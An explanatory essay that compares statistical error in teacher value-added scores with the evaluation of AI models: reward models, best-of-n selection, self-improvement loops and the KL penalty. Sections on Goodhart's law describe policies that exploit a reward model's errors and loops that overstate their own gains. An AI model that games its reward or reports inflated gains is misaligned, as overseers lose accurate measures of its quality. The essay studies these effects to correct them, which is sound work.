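Developers also use scores to decide which of two models is better. This puts them much closer to the school district's position, because they make one decision about a model from a limited set of questions. A score of 50 percent on a 30-question test, the length of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Lv and colleagues used that test as well as MATH-500, and scores fluctuated more on the two harder tests in their set. In one case, a model trained with rewards reversed for 20 percent of the questions reached a higher peak score than the model trained without noise, and the wrong rewards are unlikely to be the reason.

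Their comparison of reward models has the same problem. The 4-point advantage of the 85 percent model over the 75 percent model was measured on 200 prompts. The standard error of a net win rate can be as high as 7 points with that many prompts, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a fairly large one.

The reliability formula applies here with questions in place of students. Suppose the true accuracies of a set of models have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 50 percent. A test of 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points, which gives a reliability of 0.5, about the same as one year of a teacher's scores. Reaching 0.9 would take 900 questions. This calculation understates reliability if all the models answer the same questions, because unusually hard questions then lower every score, and the effect partly cancels out when the models are compared.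 Developers can write more questions or sample more answers, while a teacher would have to wait another eight years to reach 0.9.

### Accurate rewards that barely separate outputs

Reliability depends on both the amount of noise and the spread of real differences, so a reward model can fail even without noise if the spread is too small. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied *reward variance*, which measures how far apart a reward model scores the outputs that a policy is likely to produce. Accuracy depends only on the order of the outputs. A reward model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 can be perfectly accurate, but those scores barely push the policy toward the best answer.

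The time training needs to achieve a given improvement has a proven lower bound proportional to the reward variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound rises by a factor of ten. This holds however accurate the reward model is.

They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. A high-quality reward model stood in for true human preferences so they could measure real improvement. They trained five imperfect reward models, which ranked 59 to 66 percent of the policy's own outputs correctly and had reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. They also made a perfectly accurate one by shrinking the differences between the true rewards without changing their order, which left a variance of 0.11. The policy improved significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with the less accurate ones. Across all the rewards they tried, the correlation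 with true improvement after one pass through the data was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun to exploit the model's errors. The result is about how fast a policy learns early on, and Razin and colleagues do not recommend inaccurate reward models.

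Multiplying rewards by a larger number, or rescaling them within each group as GRPO does, doesn't make them more reliable, because it enlarges the chance error as much as the real differences between outputs. If the standard deviation is 0.02 for the real differences and 0.1 for the chance error, reliability is 0.04, and multiplying every reward by ten leaves it at 0.04. If the real differences had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the error stayed the same, reliability would be 0.8. The old teacher evaluations that rated nearly everyone good or great had a similar weakness, because their scores differed so little.

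Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give widely different rewards to one policy's outputs and nearly equal rewards to another's. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with the same four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the largest true improvement varied by language model.

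## Picking the highest score, the winner's curse and shrinkage

Chance errors largely cancel when a training algorithm adds up thousands of rewards, but not when somebody picks the highest score from a list. A high score can come from quality, luck or both, so the top candidate has usually had better luck than the rest. Its next score tends to be lower, although the candidate has not changed. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the company that wins an oil field tends to be the one that most overestimated the oil.

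School districts pick by score when they give a bonus to the highest-scoring teacher or dismiss the lowest-scoring one. AI developers do the same when they keep the highest-scoring of several answers, instructions or models.

### Sixteen candidates, half skill and half luck

Suppose there are 16 candidates, either teachers competing for one bonus or answers to one prompt. Their true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score adds an independent error, also with standard deviation 1, so reliability is 0.5. Because variances add, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50.

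Half the variance in the scores comes from true quality, so on average half of the winner's lead is real. The winner scores 2.50 standard deviations of true quality above average but is actually 1.25 above. The truly best candidate would be 1.77 above, so picking by score achieves 71 percent of the possible gain. That is the square root of the reliability, the same fraction that applied to tenure decisions in the Florida study by McCaffrey and colleagues.

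The winner is therefore still a good choice, and the mistake is believing the 2.50. Similarly, the lowest-scoring of 16 teachers scores 2.50 below average but is really 1.25 below. A district that replaces that teacher with an average one gains 1.25, half the difference in scores.

More candidates and more careful measurement have different effects:

| Candidates | Measurements of each | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
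|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 1 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.97 | 1.58 |

The last two rows each use 64 measurements. Measuring 64 candidates once each finds a slightly better winner, but its score is twice its true quality. Measuring 16 candidates four times each finds a slightly worse winner, with a score much closer to its true quality. A noisy search can therefore find a good candidate but give a poor estimate of how good it is.

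### Shrinking a teacher's score

Statisticians correct for the winner's curse with *shrinkage*, which pulls each score towards the average, and further the less reliable it is. The usual version, empirical Bayes, combines two pieces of information about a teacher: the teacher's own score $s$, and the distribution of true effects among all teachers, with average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_\theta^2$. If the score's error has variance $\sigma_e^2$ and everything is normal, the log probability of a true effect $\theta$ is, up to a constant,

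$$-\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2} \;-\; \frac{(s-\theta)^2}{2\sigma_e^2}$$

The first term penalises effects that are rare among teachers, and the second penalises effects far from the observed score. Setting the derivative to zero gives the most probable effect, which for a normal distribution is also the average one:

$$\hat\theta = \lambda s + (1-\lambda)\mu, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

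The weight $\lambda$ is the reliability. The method is "empirical" because the district estimates $\mu$ and the two variances from its own data.

In the invented district from the discussion of chance error, a class of 25 gave a one-year reliability of 0.53. If a teacher there scores 0.30 student standard deviations above average in one year, the shrunken estimate is 0.53 × 0.30 + 0.47 × 0, or +0.16. That estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so there is about a 6 percent chance that the teacher is below average. If the teacher instead averages +0.30 over three years, reliability rises to 0.77 and the estimate to +0.23.

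The formula shrinks the top score among the 16 candidates from 2.50 to 1.25. This estimate needs no further correction for the number of rivals the winner beat. If the district uses the right distribution of true effects, the formula's estimates are right on average for candidates at every rank.

Animal breeders were using the same equation by the 1930s. In their version,

$$R = h^2 S$$

In the breeder's equation, $R = h^2S$, $S$ is how far the animals chosen as parents exceed the herd's average, $R$ is how far their offspring exceed it, and $h^2$, the heritability, is the share of the variation that parents pass on. If a herd averages 9,000 litres of milk a year, the chosen parents average 10,000 and the heritability is 0.3, a breeder should expect 9,300 from the next generation. Heritability corresponds to reliability in value-added scores, which William Sanders came to from animal breeding.

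### What shrinkage leaves uncorrected

The formula treats any difference between teachers that recurs each year as real. Suppose some teachers in the invented district get easier classes every year in ways the controls miss, and this adds a stable error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the scores. The district would estimate a reliability of 0.56 from the agreement between years, although only 0.50 of the variation would reflect teaching. It would therefore shrink the scores slightly less than before, and the teachers with easier classes would keep most of their advantage.

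In *An Evaluation of Empirical Bayes's Estimation of Value-Added Teacher Performance Measures* (2015), Cassandra Guarino and colleagues used simulated and real student data to examine how shrinkage affects teacher rankings. Empirical Bayes estimates generally ranked teachers well when students were assigned to them at random, and worse when they were not. When assignment was not random, the best methods controlled explicitly for how schools assigned students to teachers. Shrinking the estimates did little by itself to improve the rankings.

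That last finding follows partly from the algebra. If every teacher has the same amount of data, shrinkage multiplies each teacher's distance from the average by the same number, so the order stays the same. The order can change only when teachers have different amounts of data. In the invented district, reliability is 0.39 for a class of ten students and 0.53 for a class of 25. A teacher with ten students who scores −0.40 and a teacher with 25 students who scores −0.30 both end up at −0.16 after shrinkage.

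Shrinkage pulls scores from small classes more strongly toward the average, which is reasonable if class size is unrelated to teaching quality. But Mehta (2019), in *Measuring quality for use in incentive schemes*, found that the best and worst teachers in Los Angeles had the smallest classes. Principals might give weak teachers fewer students to protect the school's pass rate, and give strong teachers small classes to keep them, since they cannot offer higher pay. Whatever the reason, shrinkage then most affects the scores of the teachers a district most wants to identify. In Mehta's calibrated model, a district looking for the bottom 1 percent of reading teachers made 9 percent more classification errors with shrunken scores than with raw ones.

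Shrinkage also affects teachers' incentive to improve. When reliability is 0.39, a true improvement of 0.10 in a teacher's results raises the shrunken score by only 0.04. If all classes were the same size, the district could make up for this by paying more for each point, and Mehta shows that it would then have no reason to prefer raw or shrunken scores. When class sizes differ, no single rate can make up for the shrinkage for every teacher. With class sizes that vary as they do in Los Angeles, switching from shrunken to raw scores raised output in the model by 2 percent.

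These losses are modest, and they come from comparing only two kinds of score in a model that assumes value-added scores contain no systematic error. If class size helps predict teacher quality, a better formula would shrink scores from small classes towards the average for small classes. Mehta notes that no existing incentive scheme uses all the available information in this way.

The same assumption is a problem for researchers who use shrunken scores to study what good teachers do for students' later lives. Noise in raw scores makes their relationship with outcomes such as adult earnings look weaker than it is. *Automatic Inference for Value-Added Regressions* (Xie, 2025) proves that shrunken scores remove this bias when the size of a teacher's error is unrelated to the teacher's true effect. *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression* (Chen,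 Gu and Kwon, 2025) argues that this condition is often unrealistic. It recommends an older correction, which estimates the relationship from raw scores and divides it by the scores' reliability. This correction works even when class size and teacher quality are correlated. When Chen and colleagues applied both methods to two published studies, one of teachers and one of patent examiners, the choice of method made a potentially important difference in one of them.

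### Matching teachers to students

A district can match teachers to the students they teach best, rather than only ranking them from best to worst, and rearrange classes accordingly. This offers a larger gain, because a teacher who is average overall may be excellent with students who are behind, but it also creates many more chances to mistake error in the scores for skill.

If a district divides a class of 25 into five types of student and estimates a separate effect for each, every estimate rests on about five students. In the invented district, the reliability of one year's estimate would fall from 0.53 to 0.27, assuming that true effects for each type varied as much as overall effects. The district would then search these noisier estimates for the best matches. *Welfare Added?* (Eastmond, Ricks and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between better targeting and a "growing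 winner's curse". The best assignments in the paper used few student types, based only on earlier achievement, but several outcomes instead of mathematics alone.

Even after correction for the overfitting, the assignments raised students' average lifetime earnings by $3,000 in present value. Lower-achieving students gained 66 to 142 percent more than under simpler policies, such as removing low-scoring teachers. The winner's curse here limited how finely the assignments were worth tailoring, but the scores were still useful.

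But such corrections can fail. A common precaution is to split the data in two, choose the assignments with one half and evaluate them with the other. This works against chance error because chance errors differ between the halves. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that it does not work when the model used to evaluate a policy has a bias that both halves share. Shrinkage can produce such a bias. Suppose a group of refugees has equally poor chances of finding work in every city, but one small city has taken so few of them that shrinkage pulls the model's estimate for that city up towards the average. An algorithm that picks the placements with the highest estimates will send the group there, and a second model fitted to the other half of the data will repeat the overestimate and appear to confirm the gain.

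The effect can be large. In a simulated refugee placement programme where no policy could beat random placement, the standard evaluation still showed employment gains of about 60 percent. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22 to 75 percent. The real programmes may well work, since one of the research groups behind those estimates later established gains with a method that does not rely on a predictive model. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven decisions, 53 used the kind of evaluation that is vulnerable to this effect.

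### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Some AI systems improve themselves by proposing a change, testing it on a small set of questions and keeping it if the score goes up. Each step picks a winner from noisy scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, October 2026) measured how this affects the scores the systems report.

In their main experiment, a small Qwen model started with a one-sentence instruction for a task such as sorting questions by type or solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 generations, a model was given the current instruction and four examples of failures, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on the same *selection set* of 16, 64 or 256 questions every time, and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The researchers measured how good each instruction really was on 600 other questions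 that the loop never saw. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran each of four combinations of model and task eight times.

With 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the unseen questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. In one task, classifying customers' questions to a bank, the loop's score with 16 questions rose 12.5 points, while true accuracy ended 0.6 points below its starting level, which is no detectable change.

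The losses were possible because most rewrites were bad. The first rewrite often helped, since a one-sentence instruction leaves plenty of room for improvement, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. In exploratory runs, Hu and Tang also compared the winning rewrite's measured lead over its three rivals with its lead on questions not used to choose it. When they chose the winner using 16 questions, between 1 and 51 percent of its lead remained on the other questions, depending on the model and task. The 16 candidates in the worked example, at 50 percent, are therefore near the top of this range. A shrinkage formula of the kind derived above predicted these percentages to within about 6 points on average.

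If the formula describes the problem so well, it ought to improve the decisions. When most proposals are harmful, a small measured gain is more likely to be luck than progress. Suppose rewrites lower accuracy by 3 points on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the error with 16 questions has a standard deviation of 8. Setting the shrunken estimate above zero gives a threshold of

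$$\text{required gain} = 3 \times \frac{8^2}{5^2} \approx 7.7 \text{ points}$$

One extra correct answer out of 16 raises the score by 6.25 points, so the loop should require two. With 256 questions, the error is a quarter as large and the threshold drops to half a point.

Hu and Tang compared a rule based on this reasoning, with values estimated from pilot runs, with the greedy rule of accepting any measured gain. Over whole runs with 16 questions, it ended 2.1 points behind the greedy rule (standard error 1.1). Another rule, which chose the best rewrite on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half, ended 1.6 points behind (standard error 1.2). Both differences could be due to chance, so the experiment shows neither benefit nor harm from these rules. A conventional significance test did reduce progress on the question-sorting task, by 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another.

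One possible reason is that the greedy rule becomes stricter by accident. Once an instruction has won through luck on 16 questions, every later rewrite has to beat that lucky score on the same questions. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. The measured gains are consistent with this explanation. Gains over an instruction that had already won a round were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points the formula gives for fresh questions. Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause, and drawing new questions in every generation did not raise the final gain in the one setting they tested.

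Larger selection sets improved the instructions themselves on some tasks. On question sorting, the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points when the set grew from 16 to 256 questions. On school mathematics there was no clear rise. In GEPA, a published tool for improving instructions, more questions did not help when the number of scored answers was fixed. After 2,250 scored answers, the version with 16 questions had built up a pool of 91 candidates and the version with 256 had nine, but their true gains on question sorting were nearly the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. Their reported gains differed much more, because the version with 16 questions overstated its gain by 26.5 points. The last two rows of the table show the same pattern, in which a wide, noisy search finds about as good a winner but overstates its gain by much more.

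Testing the first and the latest instruction on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This test takes only about a tenth of the budget of a loop with 16 questions. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain, so a developer needs a few hundred questions to tell whether one particular run worked.

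### Reward models and Goodhart's law

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the one with the highest reward is chosen. With $n = 16$ and a reliability of 0.5, the calculation is the same as for the 16 candidates. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated several versions of the law and called the one caused by noise alone *regressional Goodhart*. It occurs even when nobody games the measure, because a score is quality plus error, and choosing high scores therefore also favors large positive errors.

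When errors are normally distributed, the harm is limited. At a reliability of 0.5, a best-of-$n$ winner's expected true lead over the average answer is half its measured lead, whether $n$ is 16 or 16,000, and this true lead keeps growing with $n$.

Under the same assumptions, a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers fixes its reliability $\lambda$ through the formula

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\lambda}$$

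A reliability of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 75 percent. Two reward models with that accuracy should therefore lose the same share of their apparent gains. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same human preferences, each with a different share of the labels flipped, and treated each in turn as the truth and the others as imperfect copies. They then optimized a policy against each model and recorded how much of the possible gain the policy achieved, as scored by the "true" model.

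Reward model accuracy predicted the outcome, with a correlation of 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. But policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could get quite different results, and the overoptimization did not follow the pattern that normally distributed errors imply.

Accuracy gives every pair of answers the same weight, while optimization depends mostly on the answers at the top. One reward model may confuse mediocre answers with slightly worse ones, while another may rank ordinary answers perfectly but give a few terrible ones the highest rewards. Both can rank three pairs in four correctly, but the user will get a terrible answer only with the second. The results of Wen and colleagues fit this explanation. For reinforcement learning, which optimizes harder than best-of-$n$, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the preferred answers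 in the test pairs came from near the top of the quality range. For the same labelling budget, tests with more answers per prompt also predicted the outcome better than tests with a single pair.

### When a very high score is bad news

The damage those errors can do at the top depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose an answer scores 10, far above the typical score. It could have a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or average quality and an error of 10.

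If quality and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 10 most likely combines a quality of about 5 with an error of about 5. The logarithm of a normal distribution's probability falls with the square of the deviation, so one deviation of 10 is much rarer than two deviations of 5 together.

If the errors instead have a heavy tail, so that their probability falls only with the cube of their size, an error of 10 is just eight times rarer than an error of 5. An answer with a quality of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than an average one. A score of 10 is therefore about 30,000 times more likely to come from an average answer with an error of 10 than from an answer with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, so it is almost no evidence that the answer is good.

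When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, best-of-$n$ sampling works at small $n$, because a few candidates are unlikely to include an enormous error and the winner is better than average. As $n$ grows, such an error becomes more likely, and the winner's true quality falls back towards the average while its reward keeps climbing. Heavy-tailed noise can eventually cancel the entire gain from selection, whereas thin-tailed noise only reduces that gain.

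The linear shrinkage formula doesn't protect against this, because it multiplies every lead by the same $\lambda$. It would shrink a score of 10 to 5 when the right estimate is close to 0. A correct formula for heavy-tailed errors would give more weight to moderately high scores than to extreme ones.

### The KL penalty as a form of shrinkage

AI developers have their own way of holding back a policy that trusts its rewards too much, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, of strength $\tau$, in the standard training objective. Like shrinkage, the penalty pulls an optimistic result back towards a cautious starting point, and in one case the two are mathematically the same. If a developer multiplies every reward by a reliability $\lambda$, the objective becomes

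$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;=\; \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\tau}{\lambda} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best. Halving all the rewards therefore has the same effect as doubling the strength of the penalty. (With GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within each group, halving them would do nothing, and the developer would have to change $\tau$.)

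The penalty does not, however, correct the reward that the developer sees. If rewards under the reference policy are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\tau$ raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\tau$. With a reliability of 0.5, true quality rises by half that amount. Doubling $\tau$ halves both gains, so the reported improvement is still twice the real one. A shrunken teacher score, by contrast, is meant to be right on average without further correction.

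A district also uses the measured noise to calculate how much to shrink scores, and can do so separately for every teacher. Developers usually set one $\tau$ for all prompts, however noisy the reward is on each. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025), a paper on choosing treatments for individual people from experimental data, shows how the adjustment could vary with noise instead. It works out which new policy has the best chance of proving better than the old one in a statistical test. That policy stays close to the one that produced the data and makes a small improvement with high confidence. It moves further for people whose treatments differ clearly in their effects, and less where outcomes are noisy. A plain KL penalty is the same in both cases for a given change in probabilities.

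The starting points also differ. When there is little evidence about a teacher, the average teacher is a sensible guess, because the teacher comes from that population. The reference policy is only the policy that training started from. If it answers some kind of question badly, the penalty keeps the new policy close to those bad answers, even where the reward model is reliable.

With heavy-tailed errors the penalty can fail altogether, because it limits the average change in the policy, and a change that affects few answers adds little to that average. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $M$ is $1/M^3$ under the reference policy, and the new policy produces answers with an error of at least 10,000 one time in a hundred but otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least 100. The divergence is only about 0.22, because it depends on the logarithm of the one-in-a-trillion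 chance of such errors under the reference policy. True quality hardly changes, since 99 percent of the answers are the same as before. With normal errors, the same change would produce a divergence of about 500,000, and the penalty would rule it out.

In 2024, Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved the general result and called it *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward while diverging very little from the reference policy and being no better than it. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the divergence penalty raises true quality. The reward models they examined had errors consistent with light tails, so the heavy-tailed failure was a possibility rather than something they observed in those models. The light-tailed result also requires errors to be independent of quality, which is hard to guarantee once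 a policy has learned which features of an answer the evaluator overrates.

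## Systematic error and how to test for it

Averaging and shrinkage do not remove systematic error. One source of this error is how schools assign students to teachers. Principals consider parents' requests, teachers' specialities and their own opinion of each child, and a value-added model has data on very little of this.

Economists argued for more than a decade about how large the resulting error is. AI researchers have an easier job in one respect, because they can rewrite an answer and score it again.

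### How a teacher gets credit for the class

Value-added models correct mainly for last year's test scores, and a test score is an imperfect measure of what a student knows. Suppose a test has a state average of 50, and students with an average teacher keep their place relative to other students. If knowledge accounts for 80 percent of the variation in last year's scores and luck for the rest, a regression predicts this year's scores by multiplying each student's distance from the average by 0.8. It predicts 58 for a student who scored 60, because that student probably had some good luck.

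Suppose a principal knows from homework and from last year's teacher which children are really strong, and puts 25 of them in one class. Their true level is 60. Good and bad luck roughly cancel across the class, so it averaged 60 last year and will average 60 again with an average teacher. The model predicts 58, so the teacher gets 2 unearned points, and will get them again next year if the principal forms classes in the same way. The teacher of a weak class loses points for the same reason. This happens because luck in the earlier score makes its weight in the formula too small, which statisticians call *attenuation*.

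### Estimating effects on the year before

The economist Jesse Rothstein tested value-added models using an outcome teachers cannot affect: what students learned before entering their classrooms. In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), he used three common models to estimate the "effects" of North Carolina's fifth-grade teachers on their students' gains in fourth grade. The true effects were zero, but all three models produced large ones. The study of teachers' effects on height also used an outcome teachers cannot affect, but the effects it found were mostly noise. Rothstein's came from sorting, because schools were grouping students in ways related to their earlier gains.

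The result contradicted the assumption that schools assign students as if at random once the model has made its corrections. It did not show how much the sorting distorts teachers' scores. Putting last year's fast improvers in one class distorts the next teacher's score only if those students go on to do better or worse than the model predicts.

In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) tried to measure systematic error in value-added scores, using more than 18 million test scores from New York City and tax records for most of the students' families. Their standard was an imaginary experiment in which a district assigns students to teachers by lottery. If students whose teacher scores one point higher would then learn one point more on average, the scores are *forecast unbiased*, meaning they are right on average across a group of teachers, though they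 may be wrong for each one. The *forecast coefficient* is the number of points students actually gain for each predicted point. A coefficient of 0.8 would mean that a fifth of the predicted difference was bias.

The first test used family characteristics that the value-added model leaves out, such as parents' income and the mother's age when the child was born. These help predict test scores, so leaving them out would bias the model's estimates if high-scoring teachers got students from better-off families than the students' earlier scores suggested. The forecast bias from this source was at most 0.3 percent. Children of richer parents had slightly higher-scoring teachers, but the relationship disappeared once the model controlled for the previous year's scores.

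Unrecorded differences could still matter, so Chetty and colleagues also studied what happens when teachers change schools or grades. If a high-scoring fourth-grade teacher leaves a school in 1995, that year's fourth graders should do worse than the previous year's, by an amount the teachers' scores predict. The comparison covers the whole grade, so it doesn't matter which students the principal put in which classroom. The forecast coefficient was 0.974, so the forecast bias was 2.6 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the bias was 9.1 percent.

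Measured the same way, forecast bias was more than 40 percent in models that left out earlier test scores and about 5 percent in models that controlled for just the student's own earlier scores. Nearly all the models that districts use include those scores.

### The dispute over 0.86

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis with North Carolina data and got nearly the same results. He then applied his earlier idea to the new method, checking whether changes in a grade's teachers also "predicted" its students' scores from the year before. When the average value-added score of a grade's teachers rose by one point from one year to the next, the incoming students' earlier scores rose by 0.144 points. Apparently, grades with better-rated teachers were also getting better-prepared students, and the method counted that preparation as part of the teachers' effect.

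Rothstein traced much of the problem to missing data. The method predicts a teacher's effect from classes in other years, so it has no prediction for a teacher who appears in only one year. Chetty and colleagues had left most such teachers out of their main analysis, along with their students. Stronger students tended to have higher-scoring teachers in both places, so leaving out whole classrooms let some of the sorting back in. Rothstein restored these classrooms and gave their teachers the average score, which is what full shrinkage implies for someone with no data. He also controlled for the students' earlier scores. The forecast coefficient fell with each change:

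| Data and method | Forecast coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, original method | 0.957 | 0.034 |
| North Carolina, original method | 1.030 | 0.021 |
| North Carolina, controlling for earlier scores | 0.933 | 0.015 |
| North Carolina, all classrooms | 0.904 | 0.022 |
| North Carolina, all classrooms, controlling for earlier scores | 0.860 | 0.017 |

(The New York figure differs from 0.974 because every row here also allows for changes that affect a whole school in a given year.)

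Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in a reply also called *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, rejected both changes. They argued that earlier test scores can't serve as a check, because value-added scores are themselves estimated from earlier test scores in the same schools. A good year for a whole school raises both its teachers' estimated effects and the earlier scores of the students about to move up a grade, so the two will be correlated even if the method is sound. Chetty and colleagues reproduced this correlation in simulated data with no bias. When they left out teachers in the New York data who had taught the same students the year before, the link with earlier scores fell from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052, and the forecast coefficient did not change significantly.

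Chetty and colleagues also objected to assigning the average score to teachers whose scores were missing. Teachers in the same school tend to resemble one another, so a teacher with a missing score in a strong school is probably better than average. Ignoring this adds error to the measured change in teacher value-added, which lowers the forecast coefficient even when the data are missing at random. In schools with no missing data, they found no evidence of forecast bias in New York, North Carolina or Los Angeles. Rothstein considered those estimates too imprecise because they use less than a third of the observations. Chetty and colleagues replied that the standard error had risen only from about 2 to 4 percentage points.

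The overlap between test scores can't easily explain one of Rothstein's results. Test scores predicted only from students' demographic characteristics, which teachers cannot affect, also rose slightly when a grade's teachers improved, with a coefficient of 0.035. The coefficient fell to 0.001 when he included all the classrooms, so the missing data probably caused some bias in North Carolina. Chetty and colleagues found no such pattern with parents' characteristics in New York. Nobody has settled how much of the fall to 0.860 reflects sorting and how much comes from the scores Rothstein filled in.

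By this stage the disagreement was fairly narrow. Even on Rothstein's figures, about 86 percent of the predicted difference between teachers was real on average. Chetty and colleagues argued that the choice between 86 and 96 percent is not critical when a district decides whether using the scores would help students. Rothstein was more concerned about the individual teachers a district would misjudge. Chetty had also testified in support of the challenge in *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit over teachers' job protections, and Rothstein had testified for the defence.

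### Real lotteries

A few researchers have run the experiment Chetty and colleagues imagined. The largest trial was part of the Measures of Effective Teaching project, which the Gates Foundation funded. In *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013) rated teachers in six large districts in 2009–10 by combining value-added scores, classroom observations and student surveys. For the following year, they randomly assigned class lists among teachers of the same grade and subject in the same school.

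Many students and teachers did not stay where the lottery had put them. Students assigned a teacher rated one point higher ended up, on average, with one rated only 0.293 points higher. The figure was 0.744 in Dallas but 0.157 in New York. To correct for this, the researchers essentially divided the lottery's effect on test scores by its effect on the rating of the teacher students actually had. For example, if a one-point difference in assignment raised test scores by 0.28 points, the estimate would be 0.28/0.293, or 0.96. The comparison is still a fair experiment because it uses only differences that the lottery caused, but it is less precise.

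The forecast coefficient was 0.955, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.714 to 1.196. For value-added scores without the observations and surveys, it was 1.148, which is also statistically compatible with 1. The coefficient was 1.039 for mathematics and 0.697 for English, but the interval for English ran from 0.280 to 1.114.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that the ratings only measured which students a teacher had. They can't settle the dispute between Rothstein and Chetty, because 0.86 and 0.96 are both well inside the interval. The lottery also took place only within schools, so it provides no evidence on comparisons between teachers in different schools, which districts routinely make. Kane and colleagues warned that the ratings could be wrong for individuals. Many classes whose teachers had ratings in the bottom tenth made large gains.

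Results from smaller trials mostly agree. Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger (2008) randomly assigned teachers to 156 classrooms in Los Angeles and found that earlier value-added scores predicted average results without detectable bias. Steven Glazerman and Ali Protik (2015) got a similar result for elementary teachers, but not for middle school mathematics teachers.

Joshua Angrist and colleagues (2017) used admission lotteries in Boston to check value-added scores for whole schools. The forecast coefficient was 0.86, with a standard error of 0.08, which is compatible with 1. Because they had lotteries for many schools, they could also check whether each school's score agreed with its own lottery results. On this stricter test, they rejected the hypothesis that the individual scores were unbiased.

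### Right on average and wrong for individuals

Staiger, Kane and Johnson (2025), in *Why Does Value-Added Work?*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They modelled how students' knowledge builds up from year to year, treating tests as imperfect measures of it, and fitted the model to eleven years of North Carolina data. They found little evidence that some students grow faster than others every year, which could have biased their teachers' scores. The main source of bias was attenuation, which made conventional scores wrong for individual teachers. The scores were still forecast unbiased across a sample of teachers because of an offsetting relationship between the bias and the teachers' true effectiveness.

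Some algebra shows how errors can offset one another in this way. Let $\theta$ be a teacher's true effect and $b$ the lasting bias in the teacher's score, and leave out chance error. The score is $\theta + b$, and the forecast coefficient is

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\theta,\;\theta+b)}{\mathrm{var}(\theta+b)} = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2 + \mathrm{cov}(\theta,b)}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(\theta,b)}$$

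If the bias is unrelated to true effectiveness, the covariance is zero and any bias pushes $c$ below 1. Rothstein's preferred value of about 0.85 then implies that the variance of the bias is 18 percent of the variance of true effects. But $c$ also equals 1 whenever $\mathrm{cov}(\theta,b) = -\sigma_b^2$. The scores are then too high for teachers who are somewhat less effective and too low for those who are more effective, by just enough to keep the average prediction right.

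Suppose School A has two teachers with true effects of −3 and +1, and School B has two with −1 and +3. A poor model gives all teachers their school's average, so both teachers in School A score −1 and both in School B score +1. The predicted and true average differences between the schools' teachers are both 2 points, so the scores are forecast unbiased. But every score is off by 2 points, and the better teacher in School A ranks below the worse one in School B despite having a higher true effect.

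The real offset may be of this kind, though much smaller. Rothstein cites an estimate of −0.3 for the correlation between bias and true effectiveness among North Carolina teachers. With that correlation, the forecast coefficient would be exactly 1 if the standard deviation of bias were 30 percent of that of true effectiveness. A coefficient of 1 in a lottery would therefore not prove that any particular teacher's score was right. Chetty and colleagues agree that their method does not measure bias at the level of individual teachers, and say that this bias could be larger than Rothstein suggests even if the forecast bias is smaller.

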